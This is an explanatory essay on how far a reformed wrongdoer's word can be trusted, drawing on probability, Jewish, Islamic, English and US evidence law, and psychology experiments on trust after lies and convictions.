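Suppose the pension scheme will earn him £5,000 more than a safe alternative if it is honest, and lose him his savings of £100,000 if it is fraudulent. He should then stay out if the probability of fraud is above 5,000/105,000, or about 5 per cent. It was already 20 per cent before Dana said anything, so he should have stayed out even then.

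Her warning matters more if he starts with only a 2 per cent suspicion of fraud. After the apology, her warning would raise the probability to 3.4 per cent, and he should still invest if he has to decide at once. After the refused bribe, her warning would raise it to 9 per cent, and he should stay out, although he would still think the scheme was very probably honest. If he has time, he should usually investigate before deciding. Even at 3.4 per cent, an investigation that settled the question would be worth up to about £3,400 to him, because it would remove a 3.4 per cent chance of losing £100,000.

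He needs to be much surer before he tells his colleagues that the man who runs the scheme is a criminal. If falsely accusing an honest man is four times as bad as failing to expose a guilty one, he needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. A warning from Dana after the refused bribe isn't enough on its own to make him that sure, but it is if the accountant agrees.

The threshold is higher still if Dana asks him to put his £100,000 into a scheme of her own. If the possible gains and losses are the same as before, he has to be more than 95 per cent sure that the scheme is honest. Its honesty isn't independent of her reform. If a reformed Dana would run only honest schemes and an unreformed one only fraudulent ones, the scheme is as likely to be honest as she is to have reformed, which is 77 per cent after the refused bribe. Her recommendation doesn't change that probability, because she would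 recommend her own scheme whether or not she had reformed.

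## How religious and secular law readmit wrongdoers as witnesses

Dana's friend can roughly estimate how honest Dana is and revise that estimate next month, but a court has to decide on the day of the trial whether a witness with a bad record may testify at all. It also has to treat witnesses with similar records alike. Several legal traditions first barred certain wrongdoers from testifying, then had to decide what, if anything, would allow them to testify again.

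### A slaughterer who may have been pretending

The *Babylonian Talmud*, a collection of rabbinic law and debate from late antiquity, describes a slaughterer who passed meat as fit to eat when Jewish law forbade it. Rav Nahman, a leading rabbi, disqualified and dismissed him. The man then let his hair and nails grow as a sign of penitence, and Rav Nahman thought of reinstating him, but another rabbi, Rava, objected that he might only be pretending. Rav Iddi bar Avin's remedy was that a slaughterer under this suspicion must go where nobody knows him and either return a valuable lost article or condemn valuable meat of his own as forbidden.

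This case was about the man's right to work as a slaughterer, and the text doesn't expressly say that he was also unfit to testify. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, made that connection in the twelfth chapter of his laws of testimony. A slaughterer is much like a witness because customers can seldom tell from a cut of meat whether the animal was permitted, so they have to take his word.

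Long hair is easy to grow, and everyone who might give the man his job back could see it. People in a strange town don't know he did anything wrong, so they have no reason to watch him or be impressed. Because the meat has to be valuable and his own, honesty costs him money, and he faces the same temptation he gave in to before. Returning a lost article is less similar to his offense, since someone might return a purse and still sell bad meat, but he could probably keep the purse without anyone finding out.

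A slaughterer who knows the rule can exploit the remedy, as with any costly signal that earns a reward. He can travel to the next town, condemn an ox and accept the loss to get his job back, as long as the news reaches home. Finding a valuable lost article is harder to plan, although he could arrange for a friend to drop one.

### Tests that fit the offence

The same passage of the *Babylonian Talmud* deals with people whom the rabbis barred from serving as witnesses or judges because of how they made money. Each had to do something different to be readmitted:

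| Offender | Condition for readmission | What the condition rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Dice-player | Breaks up his gaming pieces and won't play even as a pastime | Giving up only because there is no money to be won |
| Usurer, whether lender or borrower | Tears up the bills and won't lend at interest even to a gentile | Doing no more than the biblical ban requires, since it allows interest on loans to foreigners |
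| Pigeon-racer | Breaks up his equipment and won't race even in the wilderness | Behaving well only where people can see him |
| Trader in Sabbatical produce | Stops trading when the next Sabbatical year comes | Abstaining only while there is nothing to sell |

Anyone can see that a gambler has smashed his dice, but dice are cheap, and his resolution never to play again is only a promise. The rule for Sabbatical traders is stricter than the one for gamblers. In every seventh year, Jewish law required farmers to leave their produce free for the poor, and these traders had sold it. A trader who repented the following spring got no credit from the rabbis for the next six years or so, because he had no opportunity to break the law again until the next seventh year. By contrast, a criminologist who counts years without an arrest usually can't tell how many of them offered an opportunity for crime.

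Rabbi Nehemiah held that a trader also had to give up his profits. He had to declare, for example, that he had made two hundred zuz from Sabbatical produce and was giving it to the poor. Otherwise a trader who had already made enough money could repent and live on it.

The rabbis disagreed about which sins disqualify a witness. Elsewhere in the same tractate, Abaye argues that someone who eats forbidden meat out of spite is disqualified, while Rava would disqualify only a person who sins for gain, since he might also lie for gain. Later law followed Abaye. On Rava's view, Dana's fraud would count against her as a witness, but an assault committed in anger would not. His view fits better than Abaye's with what psychologists have found about how specific people's vices are.

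Maimonides also gives tests for people whose offence was lying. Someone suspected of swearing falsely can go to a court that does not know him and announce that he is under suspicion. Or, if such a court requires him to take an oath over a large sum, he can pay the money instead. A witness caught giving false testimony must go where he is unknown and refuse a large sum offered to him to testify falsely.

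The Shulchan Aruch, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century law code, repeats the test for the false witness, as the translation in Sefaria's *חושן משפט ל"ד 5* shows. Of all these tests, it comes closest to showing what a hearer wants to know, which is whether this person would lie if someone paid him to and nobody was on guard. The refused bribe that greatly raised Dana's credibility in the calculation above was a test of this kind. But a false witness can't take the test whenever he likes. Somebody has to try to bribe him, and people who offer bribes seldom come forward to say so, so a witness who had really changed might never get the chance to prove it.

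Other offenders could regain the right to testify more easily. According to the Shulchan Aruch, a person whose offence carried a flogging could testify again once the court had flogged him. Someone who had taken other people's money remained disqualified even after he repaid it, until it was known that he had repented. But Moses Isserles, who added glosses to the code, favoured allowing an occasional thief to testify as soon as he returned what he had stolen, provided he did so voluntarily and not because a court forced him.

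According to another gloss on the Sefaria page, to be reinstated after most offences other than false swearing, an offender only had to promise the court in his own town that he would not repeat them. But if he had lost his trade because of the offence, he had to pass the same test as the slaughterer. This is sensible, because a man who can regain his livelihood by repenting has much more reason to fake repentance than one who can regain only his eligibility as a witness.

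### The repentant slanderer in Islamic law

Jewish courts asked how a wrongdoer could show that he had repented. Muslim jurists also disagreed about whether repentance was enough for him to testify again. Under the Qur'an (24:4–5), anyone who accuses a chaste woman of unlawful sex without producing four witnesses receives eighty lashes, can never have his testimony accepted, and is a *fasiq*, or wrongdoer. The passage then makes an exception for those who repent and reform.

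Jurists of the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that this exception for those who repent makes an accuser's testimony acceptable again. Hanafi jurists hold that it only removes his status as a wrongdoer, so he may never testify again even if he repents sincerely. All four schools agree that repentance does not cancel the lashes.

Part of the dispute is about grammar, as the jurist and philosopher Ibn Rushd explained in the twelfth century. Suppose a library notice says, "Members who damage books must pay a fine and may never borrow again, and they are a disgrace, except those who apologise." It is unclear whether a member who apologises may borrow again or merely stops being a disgrace. The three schools that readmit the slanderer apply the exception to everything before it unless there is a reason not to. They still require the lashes because the slandered person has a claim to that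 punishment, and they take "never" to mean for as long as he has not repented. The Hanafis apply the exception only to the words nearest to it. They add that the passage commands the lashes and the refusal of testimony but merely states that the man is a wrongdoer, so the statement begins a new sentence. They also argue that the text would not say "never" if repentance could end the ban.

Neither reading is obviously wrong. A more important disagreement is about why courts refuse a slanderer's testimony. The three schools say they refuse it because he is a wrongdoer, so the ban should end when he ceases to be one. A thief or even a murderer can testify after repenting, and it would be odd to treat a slanderer as permanently less credible than either. In Hanafi law, however, the refusal is part of his punishment. He injured someone with his words, so he loses the right to have his word accepted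 in court, and repentance doesn't restore that right, just as it doesn't undo the flogging.

Proof that a slanderer has become honest doesn't refute the Hanafi position, because the position doesn't depend on his being dishonest. The practical argument for it is that a permanent penalty protects reputations better than one a slanderer can end by repenting. But the penalty can also harm people who have slandered nobody. If a repentant slanderer is the only person who saw a debtor sign for a loan, the lender may lose his money.

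The schools that readmit an accuser have to decide what counts as repentance. A man who saw a couple having illicit sex but can't find three other witnesses is liable to the same punishment as one who made the story up. Some Shafi'i jurists required the accuser to declare that he had lied, so a man whose accusation was true would have to lie to be accepted as a truthful witness. Others therefore let him say that he was wrong to make the accusation, which he could say honestly even if it was true.

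In the best-known precedent, the caliph Umar had three men flogged for accusing al-Mughira, a provincial governor, of adultery, and offered to accept their testimony in future if they repented. According to the usual account, two of them withdrew the accusation, but Abu Bakra refused, and Umar would not accept his testimony. Jurists who readmit the repentant slanderer cite Umar's offer. Yet the scholars who collected reports of the Prophet's sayings went on relying on Abu Bakra as a source. They evidently did not think that his punishment, or his refusal to withdraw the accusation, showed him to be a liar.

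### From exclusion to cross-examination in England

English common law used to bar people convicted of treason, felonies or crimes of falsehood, such as perjury, from giving evidence. A royal pardon could restore their right to testify. So could being branded on the hand, which many first offenders received instead of hanging under a rule known as benefit of clergy. An Act of 1828 gave a completed sentence much the same effect for most crimes, but perjurers remained barred. None of this was evidence that the convict had changed. The brand and the completed sentence, like flogging in Jewish law, showed only that he had been punished.

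Jeremy Bentham attacked the exclusion of wrongdoers as witnesses in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He argued that judges were treating the risk that a witness would lie as a certainty. Even a habitual liar tells the truth most of the time and needs a motive to lie. A court that knows about his crimes is already on its guard, and if it lets him testify, it can question him and compare his story with the other evidence.

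Excluding convicts as witnesses was supposed to protect honest people from liars, but it could also protect criminals. If convicts cannot testify, a prison guard can beat an inmate with impunity as long as the only witnesses are other inmates.

Parliament ended the disqualification of convicts in 1843 with Lord Denman's Act. The Act also admitted most witnesses with a financial interest in the outcome, whom courts had excluded on the similar ground that they might be tempted to lie. American federal courts took longer to give up the old rule, but in 1918 the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to let a convicted forger testify.

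After this change, a convict no longer had to do anything to get back into the witness box. The opposing side could instead use the conviction to impeach him, that is, to attack his credibility. The categories of crime that had once disqualified witnesses became grounds for impeaching them. According to an official committee note reprinted in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, most American authorities traditionally allowed lawyers to use any felony and any crime of falsehood, however minor. Others favored allowing only crimes of dishonesty, or letting judges exclude a conviction that would do more harm than good.

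### Rules 608 and 609

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which American federal courts have used since 1975, combine parts of all these positions. Suppose the manager of the pension scheme goes on trial and Dana testifies against him.

Rule 608 covers evidence of Dana's character other than convictions. A witness who knows her may say that she is untruthful or has a reputation for it. After such an attack, another witness may say that she is truthful. With the judge's permission, the defence lawyer may also ask her about particular lies that never led to a conviction, such as one on a mortgage application. If she denies the lie, he generally can't produce the application to prove it. According to a committee note published by Justia, this ban is absolute when the evidence is offered only to show whether the witness has a truthful character.

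The ban applies to evidence of honesty as well as dishonesty. A former client of Dana's could testify that he considers her honest, but he generally couldn't describe how she corrected an overpayment when she thought no one would notice. Judges have good reasons for this, because a trial about a pension scheme could otherwise turn into a series of smaller trials about Dana. But it means that American courts mostly exclude the rabbis' preferred evidence of reform while allowing a vague opinion about her character.

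Rule 609 covers convictions and treats fraud and assault quite differently. If a crime could be proved only by proving a dishonest act or a false statement, the judge must admit the conviction, even if the crime was minor. Dana's fraud would therefore come in automatically. An assault would come in only if it was a felony, meaning here a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. As the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* shows, the test for such a felony then depends on who is testifying:

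- If Dana is an ordinary witness, the judge must admit it subject to Rule 403, which allows exclusion when the risk of unfair prejudice and similar dangers substantially outweigh its value as evidence.
- If Dana is the defendant, the judge must admit it only if its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect on her.

The defendant gets more protection because jurors who learn of her past assault may decide that she probably committed the crime she is now charged with. The distinction between the two kinds of crime broadly follows the evidence about truthfulness, but it depends on how the law defines the crime. If Dana had lured her victim to an empty house with a false story, her assault would still not normally count as a crime of dishonesty, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove a lie to prove an assault.

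Even a fraud conviction is usually inadmissible after ten years, counted from the conviction or Dana's release from confinement, whichever is later. A court can admit an older conviction only if its value as evidence, supported by specific facts, substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect and the other side has fair notice. Dana doesn't have to show that she has been honest in the meantime, so the limit protects her even if she kept lying but was never convicted for it.

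The rule does not say when the period ends, a gap Levine (2024) examines in *The Missing Endpoint of Rule 609(b)*. Different courts have used the date of the indictment, the start of the trial or the day the witness testifies. Charging Dana a few weeks earlier could therefore help a prosecutor use her conviction against her in one court but not in another.

Under Rule 609, Dana's conviction is inadmissible if she has received a pardon, annulment or certificate of rehabilitation based on a finding that she has been rehabilitated, and she has no later felony conviction. A pardon based on a finding that she was innocent has the same effect, but a presidential pardon granted only because her sentence was too long does not. This is the only part of the rule that depends on evidence of reform, but the court relies on other officials to assess that evidence, and they may be no better at it than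 those who reviewed the health-care workers' references.

A proposal to amend Rule 609 has got quite far, but the rule will not change on 1 December 2026. The only amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence that the Supreme Court (2026) ordered for that date concerns Rule 801, on hearsay. The advisory committee on the rules wants to admit a defendant's convictions for crimes not involving dishonesty only if their value as evidence *substantially* outweighs their prejudicial effect, and it wants the ten-year period to end when the trial begins. The committee gives its reasons in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

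The committee found that many courts had misapplied the current test by admitting convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime charged. Higher courts rarely correct such mistakes, because a defendant can appeal the ruling only if she testifies, and many defendants prefer to stay silent. Valladares and Nelson (2026), both federal public defenders, argue that the current test still deters their clients from going to trial and testifying.

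The committee approved the proposal by 7 votes to 2, with the Justice Department in favour. Its parent committee then approved it unanimously and asked the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policy-making body, to approve it in September. But Bantz (2026), in *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, reported on 20 October that the Conference's senior executive arm had intervened and that the Justice Department had withdrawn its support. Under the timetable the Conference published with the draft, the change could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Supreme Court adopted it and sent it to Congress by 1 May.

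The proposal would not change how courts treat convictions for dishonesty. If Friedman is right that almost any guilty defendant would deny the charge, jurors can learn hardly more from a fraud conviction than from an assault conviction about whether a defendant's denial is a lie. The amendment would therefore address only part of the problem he described.

### Witnesses who gain by changing sides

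Courts often need evidence from people who took part in the crime. The *Babylonian Talmud* describes two witnesses who testified against a man named Bar Binithus. One said he had seen Bar Binithus lend money at interest, and the other said he had borrowed from Bar Binithus at interest. Rava disqualified Bar Binithus as a witness on this evidence, although he had ruled that a person who borrows at interest is unfit to testify. Rava also held that no one can incriminate himself, so the court could accept what the borrower said about Bar Binithus and ignore what he admitted about his own conduct.

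The borrower's testimony therefore did not disqualify him as a witness, but the passage doesn't mention any reward for it. A modern cooperating witness admits his part in a crime and testifies against the others, usually expecting a lighter charge or sentence in return. A jailhouse informant typically claims that another prisoner confessed to him, and he may hope for an early release. Both seem to have gone from breaking the law to helping enforce it, but each may still be doing whatever benefits him most. Unlike the false witness in Maimonides, who had to turn down a valuable offer to testify, these witnesses have accepted one.

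Witnesses whom prosecutors reward for testifying may be telling the truth, but a false story could earn the same reward if the prosecutor believes it. A cooperating witness at least took part in the crime and can often reveal something that investigators can check, such as where the gun is. But he can tell the truth about the gun and lie about who fired it. Evidence that supports his story is of little use unless it connects the defendant to the crime, because he would know the other details even if the defendant were innocent.

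A jailhouse informant may be able to invent a confession without first knowing anything about the crime. In 1988 Leslie Vernon White, a Los Angeles prisoner who had often worked as an informant, showed sheriff's officers how. He pretended to be an official on a jail telephone and collected enough details about a murder case to claim convincingly that the suspect had confessed to him. Jurors might well have taken this inside knowledge as proof that he was telling the truth. His demonstration led to a grand jury investigation of the use of informants in the county.

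Such testimony has contributed to many wrongful convictions. In the mid-2000s, Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions examined the cases of 111 people exonerated after being sentenced to death in the United States since the 1970s. Informants who had an incentive to lie had testified in 51 of them, or about 46 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how often informants lie, because the sample contains only wrongful convictions, and prosecutors may rely on informants more in murder cases, where the victim can't testify. But it does show that cross-examination and the jury's knowledge that these witnesses were criminals often failed to prevent a wrongful conviction.

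American courts nevertheless admit both kinds of witness. Prosecutors must disclose any deal, judges often warn jurors to treat the testimony with caution, and some states don't allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone. The warning should focus on the reward, because an informant with no criminal record would have the same reason to lie if someone offered him his freedom or enough money.

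### Exclusion, tests, time and warnings

Suppose Dana used to keep the pension scheme's books, and nobody else saw the second set of accounts. A court that permanently excluded her would lose this evidence however honest she had become, and dishonest managers would have a reason to hire only bookkeepers with convictions, since they couldn't testify. Permanent exclusion is therefore hard to defend as a way of finding the truth. It makes more sense as a punishment, which is how the Hanafis understand it, but then the scheme's investors also suffer for what Dana did.

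A test such as the refused bribe could distinguish a reformed Dana from one who has merely stayed out of trouble. But it is impractical as a condition of testifying, because the court can't postpone the trial until someone offers her a bribe. It would be more useful to tell the jurors what she did when she last had a chance to steal unnoticed. Rule 608 excludes most evidence of this kind to save time and avoid distraction, which is a serious loss when a case depends on one witness.

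A time limit is much easier to apply, since a clerk can work out whether ten years have passed. It also reflects that old lies are weaker evidence than recent ones. But it treats a reformed fraudster the same as one who has kept committing fraud undetected. It is also abrupt, because jurors must hear about the fraud until the day the limit passes and usually can't afterwards.

Admission with a warning loses the least evidence, and Bentham's argument for it is persuasive where the court can check what the witness says. If Dana says the second set of accounts is in the manager's safe, the police can open the safe, and her record hardly matters. If she says the manager admitted the fraud to her over lunch, the jurors have to decide whether to believe her. They may hear about her fraud conviction but little about how she has behaved since, and admission with a warning works only if they can give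 that conviction roughly the weight it deserves.

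## How people weigh a bad record against signs of change

Psychologists have studied how people judge someone who behaves badly and then behaves better. Their results give some idea of whether jurors and friends are likely to weigh Dana's conviction correctly. In most of the experiments, participants judge the person's character or decide whether to risk money on them. Few experiments test whether participants believe what the person says. These judgements can differ, since Dana's friend might think she is a bad person and still believe her about the pension scheme, or believe her about the scheme but refuse to lend her money.

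### Opinions of bad people change quickly

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, showed participants choices that a computer model had generated for two "deciders". Each decider repeatedly chose whether to give someone in another room painful electric shocks in exchange for money. The bad decider would deliver an extra shock for about £0.43, and the good one for about £2.40. Participants predicted each choice and then learned whether they were right. After every third choice they rated the decider's character from "nasty" to "nice", and in most of the studies they also rated how uncertain they were.

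Participants easily told the bad decider from the good one, but they were less sure of their opinion of the bad decider and revised it more readily. This happened with 38 people in a laboratory and again with 163 people online, whose uncertainty ratings averaged 33 for the bad decider and 24 for the good one. The choices gave equal information about both deciders, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have learned about them equally fast. Surprise doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because a separate group, asked how most people would choose, predicted choices about midway between those of the two deciders.

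The learning model in these studies works roughly as follows, according to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*:

new estimate = old estimate + uncertainty × prediction error.

The prediction error is the difference between what the decider did and what the participant expected. A participant who is unsure of their opinion of the decider changes it more after the same prediction error. An uncertain opinion can also get worse quickly, so this isn't the same as leniency.

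Uncertainty did not make participants willing to take risks either. When the online participants could entrust money to each decider, they gave the good one about twice as much.

In another study, 189 participants also predicted how well the deciders played basketball. Both played about equally well, but participants were slightly less sure about the bad decider's skill, with an average uncertainty rating of 28.9, compared with 27.3 for the other decider. A similar effect could make people a little less sure that Dana understands pensions, although her fraud, if anything, suggests that she does.

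### Improvement and decline

Research by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien (2016) seems to suggest the opposite. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes an experiment about Barbara, a fictional office worker who sometimes held doors and paid compliments and sometimes jumped queues and gossiped. Participants imagined that her behaviour changed, and the researchers measured how many weeks the change had to last before participants considered her morally transformed. A few bad acts were enough for them to decide she had changed for the worse, but they wanted many more good acts before they would say she had changed for the better. They gave her no extra credit for merely ceasing to be mean.

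Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Siegel and colleagues mainly compared opinions of a bad person with those of a good person, while Klein and O'Brien compared improvement with decline. Another experiment by Siegel and colleagues made both comparisons. Each of 364 participants learned about either a bad or a good decider, who then began to behave either better or worse by the same amount. On average, participants changed their character ratings by 19 points for bad deciders and 15 for good ones, and by 22 points when a decider got worse and 11 when he improved.

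Bad deciders gained more than good ones by improving, but the two did not differ in this way when they got worse. If the four groups were about the same size, these averages imply that ratings changed by about 16 points when a bad decider improved, 8 when a good one improved, and 22 when either got worse. So a bad decider got more credit for improving than a good one did, but still less than a good decider lost by getting worse. (A good decider may also have had less room to rise on the scale.)

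Klein and O'Brien also asked for a different kind of answer. Someone might think slightly better of Barbara every week and still not be ready to say that she is a different person. Similarly, Dana's friend could go from thinking she is probably a liar to thinking she is about as likely to be honest as not. That is a large change, but he would not say he believed she had reformed.

It is harder to say how people would respond to a serious crime. In *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, a comment on the deciders study, Todorov (2018) observes that people often judge someone morally unworthy after a single immoral act, but leave themselves room to revise the judgement. Giving shocks that hurt but do no damage is a fairly mild wrong, and Siegel and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to assault, rape or murder. In earlier research that described thefts and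 violence to participants, bad acts influenced impressions more than good ones. People also give less credit for a good act the worse the actor's past, even when he has no ulterior motive. If this applies to Dana, she may have to do more than other people to earn the same good opinion.

### Trust after a lie

An experiment with real money shows how much difference a lie makes. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game. In each round, participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers had invented the partner, and had him return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. They told participants what he had chosen even when the participants had kept their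 money.

Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a note in which the partner promised to return $12. The notes made people more likely to pass him their money. Even in the second round, just after he had broken the first promise, a note raised that likelihood by 35 percentage points.

Before the third round, each participant received an apology, a promise that the partner would always return $9, both, or neither. The promise raised the proportion who passed their money in that round by 58 percentage points if the partner hadn't lied earlier, but by only about 7 if he had. Even without earlier lies, the promise mattered less as the partner kept returning $9, and by the sixth round it no longer made a significant difference. An apology alone made no significant difference at any stage.

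After the last round, participants rated their partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability, which is a judgement of character. The averages on a seven-point scale were:

| Message before the third round | No earlier lies | Earlier lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise and apology | 4.85 | 2.64 |

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that consistent good conduct can restore trust after selfish behaviour, but that trust never fully recovers from deception. Their model of the results implies that if the game had continued indefinitely, with no promise or apology, about 89 per cent of participants would have passed their money to a partner who had not lied, and 52 per cent to one who had.

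"Never" is too strong, because the long-run figures are extrapolated from four rounds of good conduct and the difference between them has a large margin of error. The deceived participants had also passed their money more often in the second round, when the partner kept everything, so they may have been reacting to larger losses as well as to the lies. The experiment does show that, even after five fair returns, people rated a partner who had lied lower than one who had only been selfish.

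A participant's choice is also a crude measure of trust. Keeping the money was worth $6, while passing it was worth $9 if the partner was fair and nothing if the partner kept it all. Participants who cared only about the money should have passed it if they were more than two-thirds sure of a fair return. They would change their decision if their confidence fell from 70 to 63 per cent, but not if it fell from 60 to 10 per cent. In this experiment, participants' choices closely matched their own ratings of how much they trusted the partner, which is some evidence that the choices reflected trust.

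Participants became less willing to pass their money when the experimenters announced the final round. They were more careful than most receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's game, perhaps because people notice the danger of a late betrayal more easily when told that a relationship is about to end.

### Apologies and denials

The apology in the money game didn't help, unlike those in the experiments Woodard cites, perhaps because it contained no explanation or offer to repay anything. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that most earlier experiments asked people about imaginary wrongs and their general impressions of the wrongdoer, and that some of the earlier apologies included a promise. Someone who has actually lost money may like the culprit better after an apology but be no more willing to hand over more.

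The kind of wrongdoing matters too. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that her references said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions she had supposedly done this because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in others deliberately. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

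The students rated the applicant's competence and integrity, and how willing they were to hire her, give her responsibilities and take risks on her. An apology generally helped her more than a denial when she was accused of ignorance, but a denial helped more when she was accused of deliberate misconduct. This pattern appeared in the ratings of integrity, hiring and responsibilities, but it was not statistically significant for competence or general willingness to take risks. The questions about hiring, responsibilities and risk-taking all concerned risk, but the students were not going to work with the applicant and had nothing to lose.

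Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. A competent accountant can make a mistake, so admitting one does her little harm. But people assume that an honest accountant would not falsify a return, and that a dishonest one behaves honestly much of the time. They therefore learn much more from an admission of deliberate wrongdoing than from later good conduct. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the bad act more weight than any later display of repentance. Later experiments cited by Fuoli also found that denial worked better than apology after accusations of dishonesty.

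People can reasonably prefer a denial. The accusation against the applicant was hearsay, so she might have been innocent, and it makes sense to think better of the integrity of someone who may have done nothing wrong. If a student thought she was as likely to be guilty as not, and that an innocent applicant would certainly deny the accusation while a guilty one would do so 60 per cent of the time, then a denial should have lowered his estimate of her guilt to about 38 per cent. An apology should have made him almost certain that she was guilty.

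Dana's friend already knows that Dana committed the fraud, so the finding gives Dana no reason to deny it. Denying it would give her another lie to explain. In a second study, Kim and colleagues found that when evidence of guilt emerged later, trust recovered better if the accused person had apologised than if she had denied everything.

### What jurors do with a conviction

*Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) lists three findings from Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans's 2009 study of how criminal records affect trials. A record discourages defendants from testifying, makes juries considerably more willing to convict when the case is close, and does not change how credible jurors find the defendant. If these findings are right, prior convictions affect verdicts without affecting credibility, even though courts are supposed to admit them as evidence of credibility.

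One reason juries could become readier to convict in close cases is that they may treat a defendant's criminal record as evidence of guilt, although courts mostly forbid this. Suppose the record doubles the odds of guilt, and jurors convict when they are at least 90 per cent sure. A juror who was 85 per cent sure becomes 92 per cent sure and convicts. A juror who was 30 per cent sure reaches only 46 per cent and still acquits, while one who was 99 per cent sure would have convicted anyway. The record would therefore change verdicts mainly in close cases, even if every juror gave it the same weight.

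Jurors may think it less bad to wrongly convict someone who has committed crimes before. A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict when he is more than 90 per cent sure of guilt. If he thinks a wrongful conviction is only half as bad when the defendant has a record, that threshold falls to about 82 per cent. If he is 85 per cent sure, learning of a record could then lead him to convict without changing his mind about the facts. He would also be giving an innocent defendant less protection because of crimes she had already been punished for.

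Other evidence also suggests that jurors are more likely to convict when they know about a defendant's criminal record. In 1966 Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported that, in real cases where the evidence was about equally strong, conviction rates were 27 per cent higher when the jury heard about a previous conviction. In experiments from the 1970s, mock jurors were more likely to find a defendant guilty if they knew he had already been convicted of the same type of crime. Some trial statistics show a smaller difference, with juries acquitting about 24 per cent of defendants with criminal records when they did not hear about the record and 20 per cent when they did.

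But that comparison probably understates the damage a record does. According to FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*, Eisenberg and Hans found that juries very rarely learned of a defendant's record if she didn't testify. So defendants who keep their records out of a trial usually do it by staying silent, and jurors hold silence against them. In *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin combines data from real trials with experiments on mock jurors, including a new one with 400 people, and concludes that silence hurts defendants about as much as a record does. The two groups of defendants may have similar acquittal rates because jurors penalize one for its records and the other for its silence.

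Innocent defendants with criminal records also have to decide whether to testify. Among people with previous convictions whom DNA evidence later cleared, 91 per cent had not testified at their trials, compared with 55 per cent of defendants with records in a sample of criminal cases from four counties. The lawyers for the innocent defendants mostly said they had feared the effect of the record on jurors.

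A conviction may damage a witness's credibility less than lawyers usually assume. In *This Is Your Sword*, Stanchi and Bowen (2014) simulated a civil trial and found that a conviction had no direct effect on the verdict or on the witness's credibility, whether the witness was white or African-American. The simulation came closer than the money games to measuring belief in testimony. The conviction did change how jurors approached the case, seemingly by making them think they had to believe either one party or the other. That is a poor way to decide a dispute in which both parties may be partly right, or in which a document could settle the question without anyone's word.

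How much jurors know about the conviction may also matter. Macleod (2023) found that mock jurors who knew little about the nature of a defendant's previous conviction thought a Black defendant more likely to be guilty than a white one. When the prosecutor told them more about the offence, the difference disappeared. Macleod attributes the difference to jurors filling the gap with their own prejudices. This suggests that withholding the details of an offence, which is supposed to protect the defendant, can instead expose a Black defendant to prejudice. It also suggests that Dana's friend will judge her more fairly if he knows what she did than if he knows only that she has been in prison.

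### How well people's judgements fit the evidence

People seem to be right to treat lies differently from other bad conduct. In the money game, the partner was equally selfish whether or not he lied, but his later promise helped him much less if he had lied. On Weiner's account of testimony, a lie should make that difference. Friedman's argument about defendants' motives also gives some support to jurors who don't treat a defendant as less credible because of her record. The argument doesn't cover ordinary witnesses, though, so if Dana testified as one, jurors would be wrong to ignore her fraud conviction.

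Requiring more evidence of improvement than of decline can also be reasonable. By the earlier figures for small temptations, Dana is only 1.4 times as likely to resist one if she has reformed, but 15 times as likely to give in if she has not. She would have to resist about eight temptations to offset one theft. Similarly, unpleasant colleagues often hold doors open, so Barbara's good manners may be weaker evidence of her character than her gossip is. Participants in Klein and O'Brien's experiments saw equal amounts of good and bad behaviour, but the two may not have been equally informative.

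This defence works less well for the study of the two deciders, where the researchers controlled how informative the choices were. Participants still changed their ratings about twice as much when a decider got worse as when he improved. They may have been cautious because trusting a bad person can be worse than missing a chance to deal with a good one. That is a good reason to risk less money on someone, but it is not evidence that the person is bad. If Dana's friend lowers his estimate of her honesty out of caution and also demands greater certainty before he acts on her word, he counts the same danger twice.

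All these comparisons depend on tasks much simpler than the friend's problem. The deciders and the partner in the money game were fictional strangers, Barbara's worst offence was gossip, and nobody stood to lose more than a few dollars. Dana took people's savings, and her friend has known her for years, which might make him more forgiving or might make a new betrayal hurt more. The partner's fair returns in the money game involved the same low stakes as the original betrayal, so they could not show whether participants would have trusted the partner with a pension.

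The money game may have made it too easy for trust to recover, because participants saw every fair return, even in rounds when they had kept their money and would normally not have found out. Outside the laboratory, an employer who refuses to let Dana handle the till never sees what she would have done, which is the evidence that might change his mind.

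## Advice from people who did the wrong they warn against

Former offenders often warn others against doing what they did. Suppose Dana, the convicted fraudster, meets Tom, who runs a small investment fund that has just lost money for the month. Tom is thinking of telling his investors that the fund broke even and making up the difference when the market recovers. Dana advises him to report the loss.

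She also gives him a reason. If a £1,000,000 fund loses 5 per cent and Tom reports no change, his accounts show £50,000 that does not exist. If the fund gains 2 per cent the next month and he reports that gain accurately, the fund is worth £969,000 but the accounts show £1,020,000. The gap has grown to £51,000 despite a good month. To close it, he would have to report less than the fund earned, just when he most wants to impress his investors.

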